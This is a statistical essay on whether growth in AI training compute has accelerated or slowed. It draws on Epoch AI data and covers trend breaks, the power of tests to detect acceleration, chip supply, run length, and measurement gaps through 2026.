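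The pattern is clearer for the ten largest language models, whose growth in training compute slowed around June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021), shortly after GPT-3 came out. A kinked trend fits better than a straight line by 14.9 BIC points and reduces the cross-validation error from 0.51 to 0.42. Growth after the kink is 5.0x/year (3.1 to 7.3), about the same as for frontier models in general. If the trend is also allowed to jump at the kink, the recent rate is 6.7x/year, and Epoch AI accepts that growth of up to 7x/year is consistent with the data.

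According to Epoch AI, training compute grew faster for language models than for the field as a whole because language models started small and were catching up. In 2017 the largest systems played games or processed images, and a developer could scale up a language model many times over without using more compute than other groups already were. If compute grows 9.5x/year for language models and 4x/year for the field, language models gain a factor of 13 on the field in three years. Once they reached the frontier, their compute could grow only as fast as developers could build and pay for larger clusters.

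This kind of catch-up could explain the hint of acceleration among notable models. Suppose training compute grows at 4x/year for half of them and at 9.5x/year for the other half, which start far below. The geometric mean then grows by about 6.2x/year. Once the lower half catches up, that rate falls back to 4x/year, even though growth at the frontier was 4x/year throughout. This affects the running top ten less, because small language models never entered it.

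### When BIC and cross-validation disagree

Epoch AI also estimated that the training compute of the largest models grew 5.3x/year at OpenAI (interval 2.5 to 10.2), 4.9x/year at Google DeepMind (3.8 to 6.1) and 7.1x/year at Meta (4.8 to 10.1). The starting dates differ, from 2012 for Google DeepMind to 2017 for OpenAI. For OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, the estimate is 10.9x/year, but the interval is wide (4.0 to 62.6).

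Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, looked like a possible acceleration in the company's compute growth. BIC strongly favours a break in the company's data over a straight line, by 26 points for a kink and 34 for a break with a jump. The best date for both is January 2018, nearly six years before Gemini Ultra. Recent growth is 3.5x/year with the kink, below the overall rate, and 5.2x/year with the jump, above it. The straight line has the lowest cross-validation error, 1.37 against 1.42 and 1.50 for the other two models. Epoch AI kept the straight line and concluded that Gemini Ultra was consistent with the company's earlier growth.

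The disagreement between BIC and the prediction of left-out models is too large for ordinary overfitting to explain. The published scores imply about 57 models and a likelihood ratio of 38 for the kink. As with the notable models, the disagreement probably arises because the break curves let the scatter change at the break, which improves BIC but not the prediction of left-out models.

The other groups show similar gaps. The middle column below gives the fall in squared error that the kink's likelihood ratio would imply if the scatter were constant.

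| Group | Implied fall in squared error | Fall in cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, AlphaGo included | 43% | 15% |
| Frontier models, AlphaGo excluded | 30% | 4% |
| Ten largest language models | 36% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | 49% | none (4% rise) |

Without the AlphaGo models, a trend with a kink predicts held-out frontier models only slightly better than a straight line does. Much of the kinked trend's 21-point lead in BIC may therefore reflect frontier models lying closer to the trend after 2018, which a rising threshold for inclusion would also produce. The recent growth rate is better evidence of a slowdown, because its interval of 3.6 to 4.9x/year lies just below the interval of 4.9 to 5.7x/year for the whole period. It supports a slowdown, but not at the odds of thousands to one that the BIC lead implies.

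### Possible causes

Epoch AI suggests that there was a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, meaning that experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. Once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on small but growing clusters of graphics chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get. Epoch AI considers this explanation plausible but is not confident in it, and says it lacks the information to identify the cause.

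The AlphaGo models fit the first half of this account. In 2017 one company could already train at more than 10²³ FLOP, so 10²² FLOP was not a hard limit, and other developers were using far less compute than the available hardware allowed. If the account is right, the fast growth before 2018 was a one-time catch-up, much like that of language models a few years later, and is a poor guide to growth after the spare capacity runs out.

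Sevilla and colleagues had listed other possible causes for the slower growth of large-scale models:

- the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022
- the difficulty of splitting one training run across many chips
- limits on budgets
- large models that companies kept to themselves

The chip shortage began too late to have caused a slowdown in 2018, though it could have prolonged one. Engineering difficulty and budgets are more consistent with that date, and both are compatible with Epoch AI's account.

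A running top ten can include only models with a compute estimate, and developers of some of the largest recent models have published too little information to make one. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models known to exceed 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might, including Anthropic's Claude 3. If the models without estimates were larger than those with estimates, frontier compute grew faster after 2018 than the fitted curves show.

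## How large an acceleration the tests could miss

A test can fail to find an acceleration because there was none, or because the data are too noisy to show it. In climate research, for example, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues searched temperature records from 1850 to 2023 for a recent acceleration in warming and did not detect one (*A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, 2024). Shortly afterwards, as Vera-Valdés recounts, another team used data up to 2024 and reported acceleration with more than 98% confidence. The second team used different tests, and 2023 and 2024 were exceptionally warm. The two results are compatible, because failing to detect an acceleration doesn't show that warming was steady.

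### Power, intervals and equivalence

Power is the probability that a test detects an acceleration of a given size when one has occurred. A test may have high power to detect a tenfold rise in the growth factor but very little to detect a 50% rise. A report of "no acceleration" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states how large an acceleration the test could have detected.

Analysts can often calculate a test's power before they have the data. McLeod and Vingilis (2005), in *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, did so for a study of whether later closing times for bars in Ontario had led to more late-night road deaths. If deaths were fairly strongly correlated from month to month, a test using five years of data would have a 76% chance of detecting a rise of one standard deviation, and one using seven years would have an 87% chance. They decided the two extra years of data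 were worth paying for.

Power describes how likely a test is to detect a given change, before the data are seen. Once the data are in, a confidence interval shows which growth rates they rule out. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every change large enough to matter. For example, an analyst might decide that growth between 2.7x and 6x/year, within a factor of 1.5 of 4x, is close enough to steady. At the 5% level, growth passes the test only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that range. With poor data, an ordinary test tends to retain steady growth as the default, whereas an equivalence test is inconclusive.

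### The standard error of a growth rate

The precision of a fitted growth rate depends on how widely the models scatter, how many there are and how far apart their release dates lie. For models spread evenly over a window,

standard error of the slope = s√12 / (T√n)

where s is the scatter in OOM, T is the length of the window in years and n is the number of models. The √12 is there because dates spread evenly over T years have a standard deviation of T/√12.

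If developers release models at a constant rate, the number of models n grows in proportion to the length of the window T, and the error shrinks as T^(−3/2). Doubling the window therefore cuts the error by a factor of 2.8, while doubling the number of models in the same window cuts it by a factor of 1.4. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) found the same relationship for environmental measurements. With monthly noise of 10%, a trend of 0.5% a year takes about 16 years to detect.

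For the 333 notable models, with a scatter of 1.8 OOM over 14.4 years, the formula gives an error of 0.024 OOM a year. Epoch AI's published interval of 3.7 to 4.6x/year implies an error of 0.030. The formula somewhat underestimates the error here, probably because the models are concentrated in the later years, so their dates are less spread out than the formula assumes.

### Growth since February 2022

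Epoch AI also estimated growth over the 27 months since its previous analysis, from February 2022 to May 2024. The result was 4.4x/year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. That is close to the long-run rate, and Epoch AI took it as a sign that the trend had held. The size of acceleration that this estimate could have revealed follows in five steps:

1. On a logarithmic scale the interval runs from 0.18 to 1.07, a width of 0.90 OOM a year.
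2. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.27 OOM a year.
3. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true change must be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four estimates in five do.
4. 2.8 × 0.27 is 0.76 OOM, a factor of 5.8. Growth would have to rise from 4x to about 23x/year.
5. The earlier growth rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 2022 interval of 3.8 to 5.3x/year (95%) implies an error of 0.037. Combining the two errors gives 0.275 and raises the detectable rate to about 24x/year.

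This calculation assumes that the analyst chose February 2022 in advance, that the models are independent and that errors in the fitted slopes are roughly normal. The new line can start at any level.

| Growth rises from 4x/year to | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 6x/year | 10% |
| 8x/year | 19% |
| 12x/year | 41% |
| 16x/year | 59% |
| 24x/year | 81% |

The test would miss a rise from 4x to 6x/year nine times out of ten. When it detected the rise, its estimate of the new growth rate would be far too high, because only estimates above about 14x/year would be significantly higher than 4x.

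Detecting a rise from 4x to 6x a year with 80% power would take a window of about six years. The rise is 0.176 OOM a year, so the standard error would have to be 0.176/2.8, or 0.063, and the present error is 4.3 times that. Because the error shrinks as T^(−3/2), the window has to be 4.3^(2/3), or about 2.7, times as long as it is now. If growth had risen to 6x in February 2022, an analyst could expect to detect it in early 2028, provided that models kept appearing at the same rate and with the same scatter. That rate is 45 to 50 models a year if the scatter is 1.8 OOM, since the published interval then implies about 105 models.

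Allowing for the uncertainty in the earlier growth rate makes it about seven years. That uncertainty also limits how small an acceleration the test can detect. McLeod and Vingilis point out that when the record before a change is short, even unlimited later data may not be enough to detect a small effect. Here, the test would never reach 80% power to detect a rise from 4x/year to less than about 5.1x/year, however long the later series became.

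The estimate since 2022 fails the equivalence test because its interval, 1.5x to 11.8x/year, extends far beyond the test's range of 2.7x to 6x/year. If growth really were 4x/year, showing that it lay inside the test's range would also take about six years. The estimate is evidence against growth above 11.8x/year, and so against an explosive rise in training compute after early 2022, but it is hardly any evidence against the moderate rise that would matter most to a forecaster.

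### Breaks within the whole series

An analyst can do better by fitting a kink to all the data from 2010, since the earlier models then help to fix where the new line starts. For evenly spread models, the standard error of the change in slope is

s√3 / (T√n × [p(1 − p)]^(3/2))

where p is the share of the window after the break. At the midpoint this is four times the error of a single line's slope, and it grows quickly towards either end. The table applies it to 333 models with a scatter of 1.8 OOM. The last column uses the likelihood ratio of 7.8 that a kink needs when the analyst has searched for its date.

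| Date of kink | Share of window after it | Detectable rise, date fixed in advance | Detectable rise, date found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | half | 4x to 7.4x/year | 4x to 8.9x/year |
| October 2020 | a quarter | 4x to 10x/year | 4x to 14x/year |
| December 2022 | a tenth | 4x to 69x/year | 4x to 160x/year |

Even with the kink in the best position, then, growth would have to roughly double for the test to detect the change reliably. It would have to triple for BIC to prefer the kink under the heavy penalty that Epoch AI appears to have used.

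The last row understates how well the tests can detect an acceleration in the real data, which contain more recent models than an even spread would. With 45 to 50 models a year at the end, the 69x/year falls to about 40x/year. That is still far larger than any plausible effect of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

For a break in February 2022, requiring the two lines to meet lowers the lowest detectable growth rate from 24x to about 15x per year. Searching for the break date raises it back up to about 23x per year.

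Late breaks are also harder to detect in other fields. In the simulations of *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024), a paper on financial risk, power was somewhat lower for breaks a quarter of the way in from either end of the data than for breaks in the middle. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) does not look for breaks in the first or last tenth of its data, and still advises care with break dates near the ends. For compute data ending in May 2024, leaving out the last tenth would exclude every break after December 2022.

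A larger change can also be harder to detect. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* describes a test for a change in average level whose power could fall to zero as the change grew. This can happen when a test estimates the noise by assuming there is no break, because a large break is then counted as noise.

### What makes real data worse

These formulas, like the scores used to choose between curves, ignore the links between models from the same developer, which can make their results misleading. In *Parametric study of E. coli incidence* (Marsland, McLachlan and Tuffley, 2021), bacteria readings from two sites less than 3 km apart on a New Zealand river had a correlation of 0.93, so the second site added almost no information. In Weatherhead and colleagues' calculations, a correlation of 0.5 between successive months increases the time needed to detect a trend from 16 years to 23.

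If the roughly 105 models since February 2022 were released in groups of four, and their distances from the trend had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would carry as much information as 42 independent models. The standard error would rise from 0.27 to 0.43 OOM a year, and the detectable growth rate from about 24x to more than 60x a year. The true correlation could be much lower, since developers often release small and large versions of a model together, and those lie far apart on the graph.

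Random errors in the compute estimates matter little for notable models. Epoch AI's "Likely" grade has a 90% interval of a factor of 10 either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude. If every estimate had an error of that size, removing the errors would reduce the scatter by only about 6%, because the models themselves differ so much in training compute.

Errors that drift over time are more serious, and adding more models does not average them out. If compute estimates were accurate in February 2022 but had become a factor of two too low by May 2024, true growth of 6x/year would look like 4.4x/year, the rate Epoch AI found. There is no evidence of such a drift, but the possibility is a reason, along with the wide interval, to be cautious about the 4.4x figure.

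**Missing models.** Random gaps in Epoch AI's database would only widen the interval, but gaps among the largest recent models would also lower the estimated growth rate. Marsland and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind at one river site, where 3 of 51 readings lacked exact values. Deleting those three changed the estimated trend in bacteria from a rise of about 10% a year to a fall of about 1%. Readings without exact values tended to come from later years, as undisclosed training runs do.

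**Changes in the record.** When the rules for including models change, the recorded level of compute may jump even though growth has not changed. An analyst who suspects such a jump has to estimate it along with the slope. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, allowing for a jump halfway through the data doubles the standard error of the slope and adds more than 50% to the years of data needed to detect a trend. Ignoring a real jump is worse, because it becomes part of the estimated trend.

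### Fewer models with less scatter

Frontier models lie much closer to their trend than notable models do. Without the two AlphaGo models, their cross-validation error is 0.53, compared with 3.27 for notable models. These are squared errors, so the typical scatter is about 0.73 OOM for frontier models and 1.8 OOM for notable ones. One frontier model therefore provides about as much evidence about a growth rate as six notable models. There are only about three and a half times as many notable models, so the smaller frontier sample gives the more precise estimate. The published intervals are consistent with this, with a standard error about a third smaller for frontier models.

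This advantage is less certain over a short recent window. If frontier models made up the same share of releases after February 2022 as over the whole period, there would be about 30 of them, and the detectable rate would be about 15x/year. If they instead entered the top ten at their average pace since 2010, there would be only 15, and the detectable rate would be 26x/year, no better than for notable models.

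Errors in the compute estimates also matter more for frontier models. If every frontier estimate were rated only "Likely", those errors could account for about 70% of the variance around the trend. In that case, better disclosure by developers would make a change in frontier growth much easier to detect, though it would help little with notable models.

### How distant a singularity the data could reveal

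A test can detect a hyperbola only if it bends far enough away from a straight line. Each curve below grows by an average of 4.1x/year from 2010 to May 2024, as in the real data on notable models. The last column gives the chance that a one-sided 5% test would reject a simple exponential in favor of the hyperbola, again for 333 evenly spread models with a scatter of 1.8 OOM.

| Singularity date | Growth in January 2010 | Growth in May 2024 | Chance of detecting the bend |
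|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.3x/year | 21x/year | 99% |
| 2040 | 2.9x/year | 7.7x/year | 70% |
| 2052 | 3.2x/year | 5.9x/year | 40% |
| 2080 | 3.6x/year | 5.0x/year | 19% |
| 2150 | 3.8x/year | 4.5x/year | 10% |
| Never | 4.1x/year | 4.1x/year | 5% |

The curve with a singularity in 2052 typically differs from the best straight line by 0.14 OOM, or about 40%. That difference is tiny compared with the scatter of 1.8 OOM, and even averaging over 333 models does not reduce the noise enough to detect it reliably.

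The test's power falls below 80% for singularity dates after about 2037. With a singularity date of 2080, the test would miss the acceleration four times out of five, and the curve is for practical purposes indistinguishable from an exponential.

By the same calculation, the likelihood ratio of 3.1 for Epoch AI's hyperbolic fit is about what a singularity in 2045 would produce. But the 90% interval around that date would run from the early 2030s to beyond 2400, so the fit provides almost no evidence about when, or whether, a singularity would occur.

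### A simulation with planted accelerations

Formulas like these leave out many details of a real analysis. Another way to measure power is to add an acceleration to artificial data and check whether the method detects it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for AI capabilities. It combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year.

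In the simulation, capabilities rose steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose two, four or eight times as fast. Typical settings were 600 models over ten years, 30 benchmarks and random noise of 0.05 units. Each model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and benchmark difficulty rose at a constant rate throughout. The researchers then estimated the capabilities from the scores, fitted a line with one break to the frontier models, and let the fit choose the date of the break. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was more than twice the slope before it.

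With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Larger accelerations made little difference to detection time. Noise mattered far more. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of 8^(2/3) = 4 predicted by the T^(−3/2) rule.

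This speed came with a high rate of false alarms. When the researchers added no acceleration to the data, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. At the average rate, if one monitoring period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught them all, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues call their detection method fairly ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further.

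The figure of two to three months does not apply to training compute, because compute data are noisier relative to their growth. On the capability scale, noise of 0.05 units equals about one month of progress. Notable models scatter around their compute trend by the equivalent of almost three years of growth, and frontier models by about one year.

The twofold threshold doesn't transfer well to compute either. Doubling a slope on a logarithmic scale squares the growth factor, so growth would have to rise from 4x to 16x per year to meet the threshold. Detecting that rise among notable models, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, would take about 2.6 years. A rise from 4x to 6x per year increases the slope by only 29%, so a detector with a twofold threshold would miss it even with perfect data.

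The simulation's design is more useful than its detection times. An analyst could keep the compute database's real release dates and scatter, add a rise in growth to 6x/year at various dates, and run the full search for a break each time. Repeating the search without the added rise would give the false-alarm rate. Adding the rise to whole families of models, or removing some of the largest recent models, would show how much grouping by family and missing models reduce the test's power. The formulas can only approximate these effects.

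## Checking the trend against later models and hardware

An analyst can also check a growth rate without searching for a break date, either by extrapolating the trend and comparing it with later models or by looking at the inputs. Training compute can accelerate only if developers increase the number of chips, the speed of the chips or the length of training runs faster than before. The largest models up to mid-2025 fit growth of 4x to 5x/year. Developers have published so little about later models that the hardware is often better documented than the training runs.

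### Predicting later models

Epoch AI's 2024 article extrapolated training compute from GPT-3, released in late May 2020, to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, using growth rates of 4x and 5x per year. The table does the same from GPT-4 to two 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.

| Starting model | Predicted model | At 4x/year | At 5x/year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
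| GPT-3 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ (pretraining only) |
| GPT-4 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The GPT-4.5 figure comes from the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, which puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. Pretraining is the long main phase in which a language model learns to predict text. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI.

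The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because Epoch AI fitted the 4–5x/year range to data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Extrapolating at the growth rates available in June 2020, 3.2x and 6.9x/year, would have given a prediction for March 2023 of between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninefold range that includes GPT-4.

Grok 4 is a fairer test, since it came out 14 months after the article. Its estimated training compute is 25 times GPT-4's after 2.3 years, which is growth of 4.0x/year. The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives 3.2x/year. Neither rate suggests an acceleration, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule one out. If growth had risen to 6x/year when GPT-4 came out, the prediction for July 2025 would have been 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 2.6 times the estimate for Grok 4. Even a "Confident" estimate could be off by that much. If the estimates for both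 models were "Confident", they would be compatible with growth of about 2x to 8x/year. GPT-4's estimate is only "Speculative", and its error alone widens the range to between 0.9x and 18x/year.

The Grok 4 estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, based on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up from there. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the usual 16-bit precision, so 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies 56% utilisation, above the 30–50% that Epoch AI's guide gives as typical for large runs. At 30–50% utilisation, Grok 4 would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training compute would have grown 3.0x to 3.8x/year since GPT-4.

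A record also reflects one company's decision. xAI chose to put a great deal of hardware into one model, and without its models this check would probably use GPT-4.5 and suggest slower growth. If the starting model, GPT-3, was a factor of two above the trend, every prediction from it is too high by the same factor. Comparing two models cannot average out such accidents the way a fit to dozens of models does.

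The evidence for 2026 is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in 2026, although another year of growth at 4x/year would have produced a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has speculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, took around 10²⁷ FLOP, which would mean growth of about 3.6x/year since GPT-4. But Greenblatt was reasoning from Anthropic's total supply of computing power, which indicates how large a run the company could have done but is weak evidence of how much compute it used.

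An earlier forecast pointed to slower growth. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an autumn 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch AI data analyst Josh You expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Growth of 4x/year from GPT-4 would have reached that size in January 2026. If the first such run came at the start of 2027, the rate would be only 2.8x/year. Josh You reasoned that the run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve users and run experiments.

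### The growth figure in November 2026

According to Epoch AI's dashboard of 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x/year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x/year). The dashboard counts the five largest language models at any time.

The figure has barely changed since May 2024, when Epoch AI found growth of 5.0x/year for the ten largest language models after mid-2020. That is some evidence against a big recent change. If growth had been 5x/year until May 2024 and models were spread evenly over the period, growth after that would have had to reach about 9x/year to raise the overall rate to 6x/year. Because there are few estimates for the latest models, it would have had to be even faster.

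However, a single rate can't show whether growth changed within the period. If growth had been 4x/year in the first half and 6x/year in the second, a straight line fitted to the whole period would give 4.9x/year, which the dashboard would round to 5x. A slowdown from 6x to 4x/year would give the same figure.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison of curves on training compute data from after May 2024. Epoch AI wrote at the time that it would look further into smoothly accelerating growth, but it later compared curves for AI capabilities rather than training compute. The best-known result on whether training compute has accelerated is two and a half years old, and it predates Grok 4 and every model trained to reason at length before answering.

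### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute is a product of its inputs, so their growth factors multiply. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each input for the ten largest models at any time, using data from 2018 onwards.

| Input | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
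| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6x/year, while the same analysis gives 4.2x/year for training compute itself. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since some models have a known number of chips but no known run length, or the reverse. When it used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x/year. Utilisation may also have contributed. It rose about 1.1x/year among the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small.

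For total growth to rise from 4x to 6x/year, the yearly growth factor of one input would have to become 1.5 times as large, or those of several inputs would have to rise by less. For example, the number of chips could grow 2.5x/year instead of 1.7x, or chip speed 2.1x/year instead of 1.4x. Chip speed is the least likely source of a sudden change, because it depends on new chip designs. A developer can order more chips much sooner than it can get faster ones, if it has the money and a data centre to house them.

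Training costs are growing 3.5x/year, according to the dashboard. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, so a frontier training run would cost about $21 billion by mid-2028 if costs kept growing at that rate. If compute grew 6x/year, with the same improvement in cost per operation, the run would cost about $36 billion.

Run length can't keep growing at this pace. At 1.5x/year, a three-month run becomes a two-year run in about five years, and long before then the developer would do better to wait. Suppose that a run has to finish by a certain date. Starting it earlier gives more training time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a logarithmic rate g, the result of a run of length L is proportional to

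L × e^(−gL)

which is highest at L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by 3x/year and that computing power per dollar grows 1.35x/year. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the longest sensible run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With the uncertainty in the inputs, the interval is 6 to 14 months.

Among the largest language models since 2020, the length of training runs has grown 1.4x/year. If that trend continues, run length will reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit comes from a simple model, which assumes that a developer can't switch to better methods during a run. Still, a developer that ignored the limit would risk releasing a language model that a competitor had already beaten with a shorter run.

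Once run length stops growing, training compute that had been growing 4.2x/year would grow only 2.7x/year if nothing else changed. For it to keep growing 4.2x/year, growth in the number of chips would have to rise from 1.7x to 2.6x/year. So even steady growth in training compute after 2027 would require one of its inputs to accelerate, and the total alone would reveal neither that acceleration nor the end of growth in run length.

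### The supply of chips

Growth in the supply of AI chips has sped up and then slowed in recent years. According to the dashboard, the total computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about 6x/year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5x/year since 2024. The later rate is roughly what one would expect from the growth in spending by the largest cloud companies, about 70% a year, and in performance per dollar, 49% a year. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI found that they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

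The largest known training runs grew by about 4x/year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, so the surge of 2023 did not carry over to them. Most of the new chips went elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models and other uses.

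Even at a leading developer, the final training run uses a small part of the company's total computing power. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research computing power went to experiments.

Single runs can grow faster than the supply of chips, because a run can take a larger share of its developer's chips and the developer can take a larger share of the world's. Grok 4's training used 246 million chip-hours, only about 0.4% of what all the AI chips sold by the start of 2025 could have supplied in a year. If the largest run grew 5x per year and supply grew 2.5x per year, that share would double each year and reach about 13% after five years.

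Leading developers have been increasing their share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its compute grew about 4x/year, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own compute each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five years.

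After that, the leading developers could increase their compute only as fast as supply grew. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x/year growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Hyperbolic growth in training compute would need the same financial feedback, so the end of this headroom would be a good time to look for it.

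The most recent spending figures may be a sign of acceleration at one developer, Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, gives growth in compute spending of 4x/year for Anthropic and 3x/year for OpenAI as of November 2026. If each dollar bought 1.49 times as much performance every year, Anthropic's computing power would be growing about 6x/year. But the price of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would lower that figure. The spending also covers all of a company's computing, including serving users.

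The computing power of the largest AI data centre more directly limits the size of a training run at one site. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x/year. With run length growing 1.5x/year, that is enough for single-site training compute to grow about 5x/year.

By November 2026 the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Three months of training there at 40% utilisation would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at 4–5x/year gives 3 × 10²⁷ to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP for November 2026, so the site had enough hardware for a training run on the old trend, whether or not anyone carried one out.

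Growth on this measure looks slower over the next few years. According to the dashboard's forecast, Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which is growth of 2.2x/year from the present record. Sites of this size take about two years to build, so most that will open by then are probably already known. Developers can still train one model across several sites, though somewhat less efficiently.

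### What counts as training since 2024

Rerunning the test properly would require more than adding the models of 2025 and 2026 to the old dataset, because developers now publish less and some of the computation that goes into a model no longer fits the definition of training compute.

Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models from after early 2025. When companies disclose anything about training compute, they often give only a limit. For example, Willison (2025) quotes a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who says Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If the missing models are the largest, their absence biases a test towards finding a slowdown.

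Filling the gaps with estimates can cause the opposite error. When Epoch AI lacks the details to estimate a language model's training compute directly, it may infer the figure by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. But developers keep finding ways to get the same scores with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year and the comparison models are a year older, the method overestimates the new model's compute by a factor of three. Repeating this error for recent models would make compute growth appear to accelerate when it had not. Epoch AI limits the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency.

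Some compute estimates, including the one for Grok 4, assume a typical increase over the previous model. This assumption pulls the data towards the existing trend, which makes an acceleration or slowdown harder to detect.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how well it does. This usually takes place after pretraining, as part of post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training for most language models. That changed after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. By one estimate, the compute used for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months, although Epoch AI expected such growth to last little more than a year.

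Suppose that pretraining stays at 100 units of compute while reinforcement learning starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months. After a year, reinforcement learning uses 1,000 units, and total training compute has grown 11-fold. An analyst who counted only pretraining would find no growth. Leaving out reinforcement learning therefore biases a test towards finding a slowdown. Including it can show a sharp acceleration. That acceleration is real, but it comes from a new kind of training catching up with the old one and can't continue for long at the same rate.

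Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning separately when a developer describes it as a distinct phase, so whether the main compute figure includes reinforcement learning may depend partly on how the developer describes it.

xAI said it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Chips also tend to achieve lower utilisation in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, and Epoch AI allows for this when it converts compute into cost. If half of a run's chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at a third of the utilisation of pretraining, an estimate that used the pretraining figure throughout would be 1.5 times too high. This error affects only recent models, so it would also look like an acceleration.

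A developer can use a large model to write training text, called synthetic data, for a smaller one. Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. Generating the text also takes compute. Leaving out both amounts understates the compute behind recent models and biases a test towards finding a slowdown.

The training compute figures for the two AlphaGo models include the compute used to simulate the games they trained on. If analysts count the compute used to generate data for 2017 models but not for 2025 models, they raise the middle of the series relative to its end, which would add to the slowdown already found among frontier models.

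**Smaller flagship models.** GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. It made more sense for OpenAI to apply these techniques to a smaller model than to spend months on another huge pretraining run.

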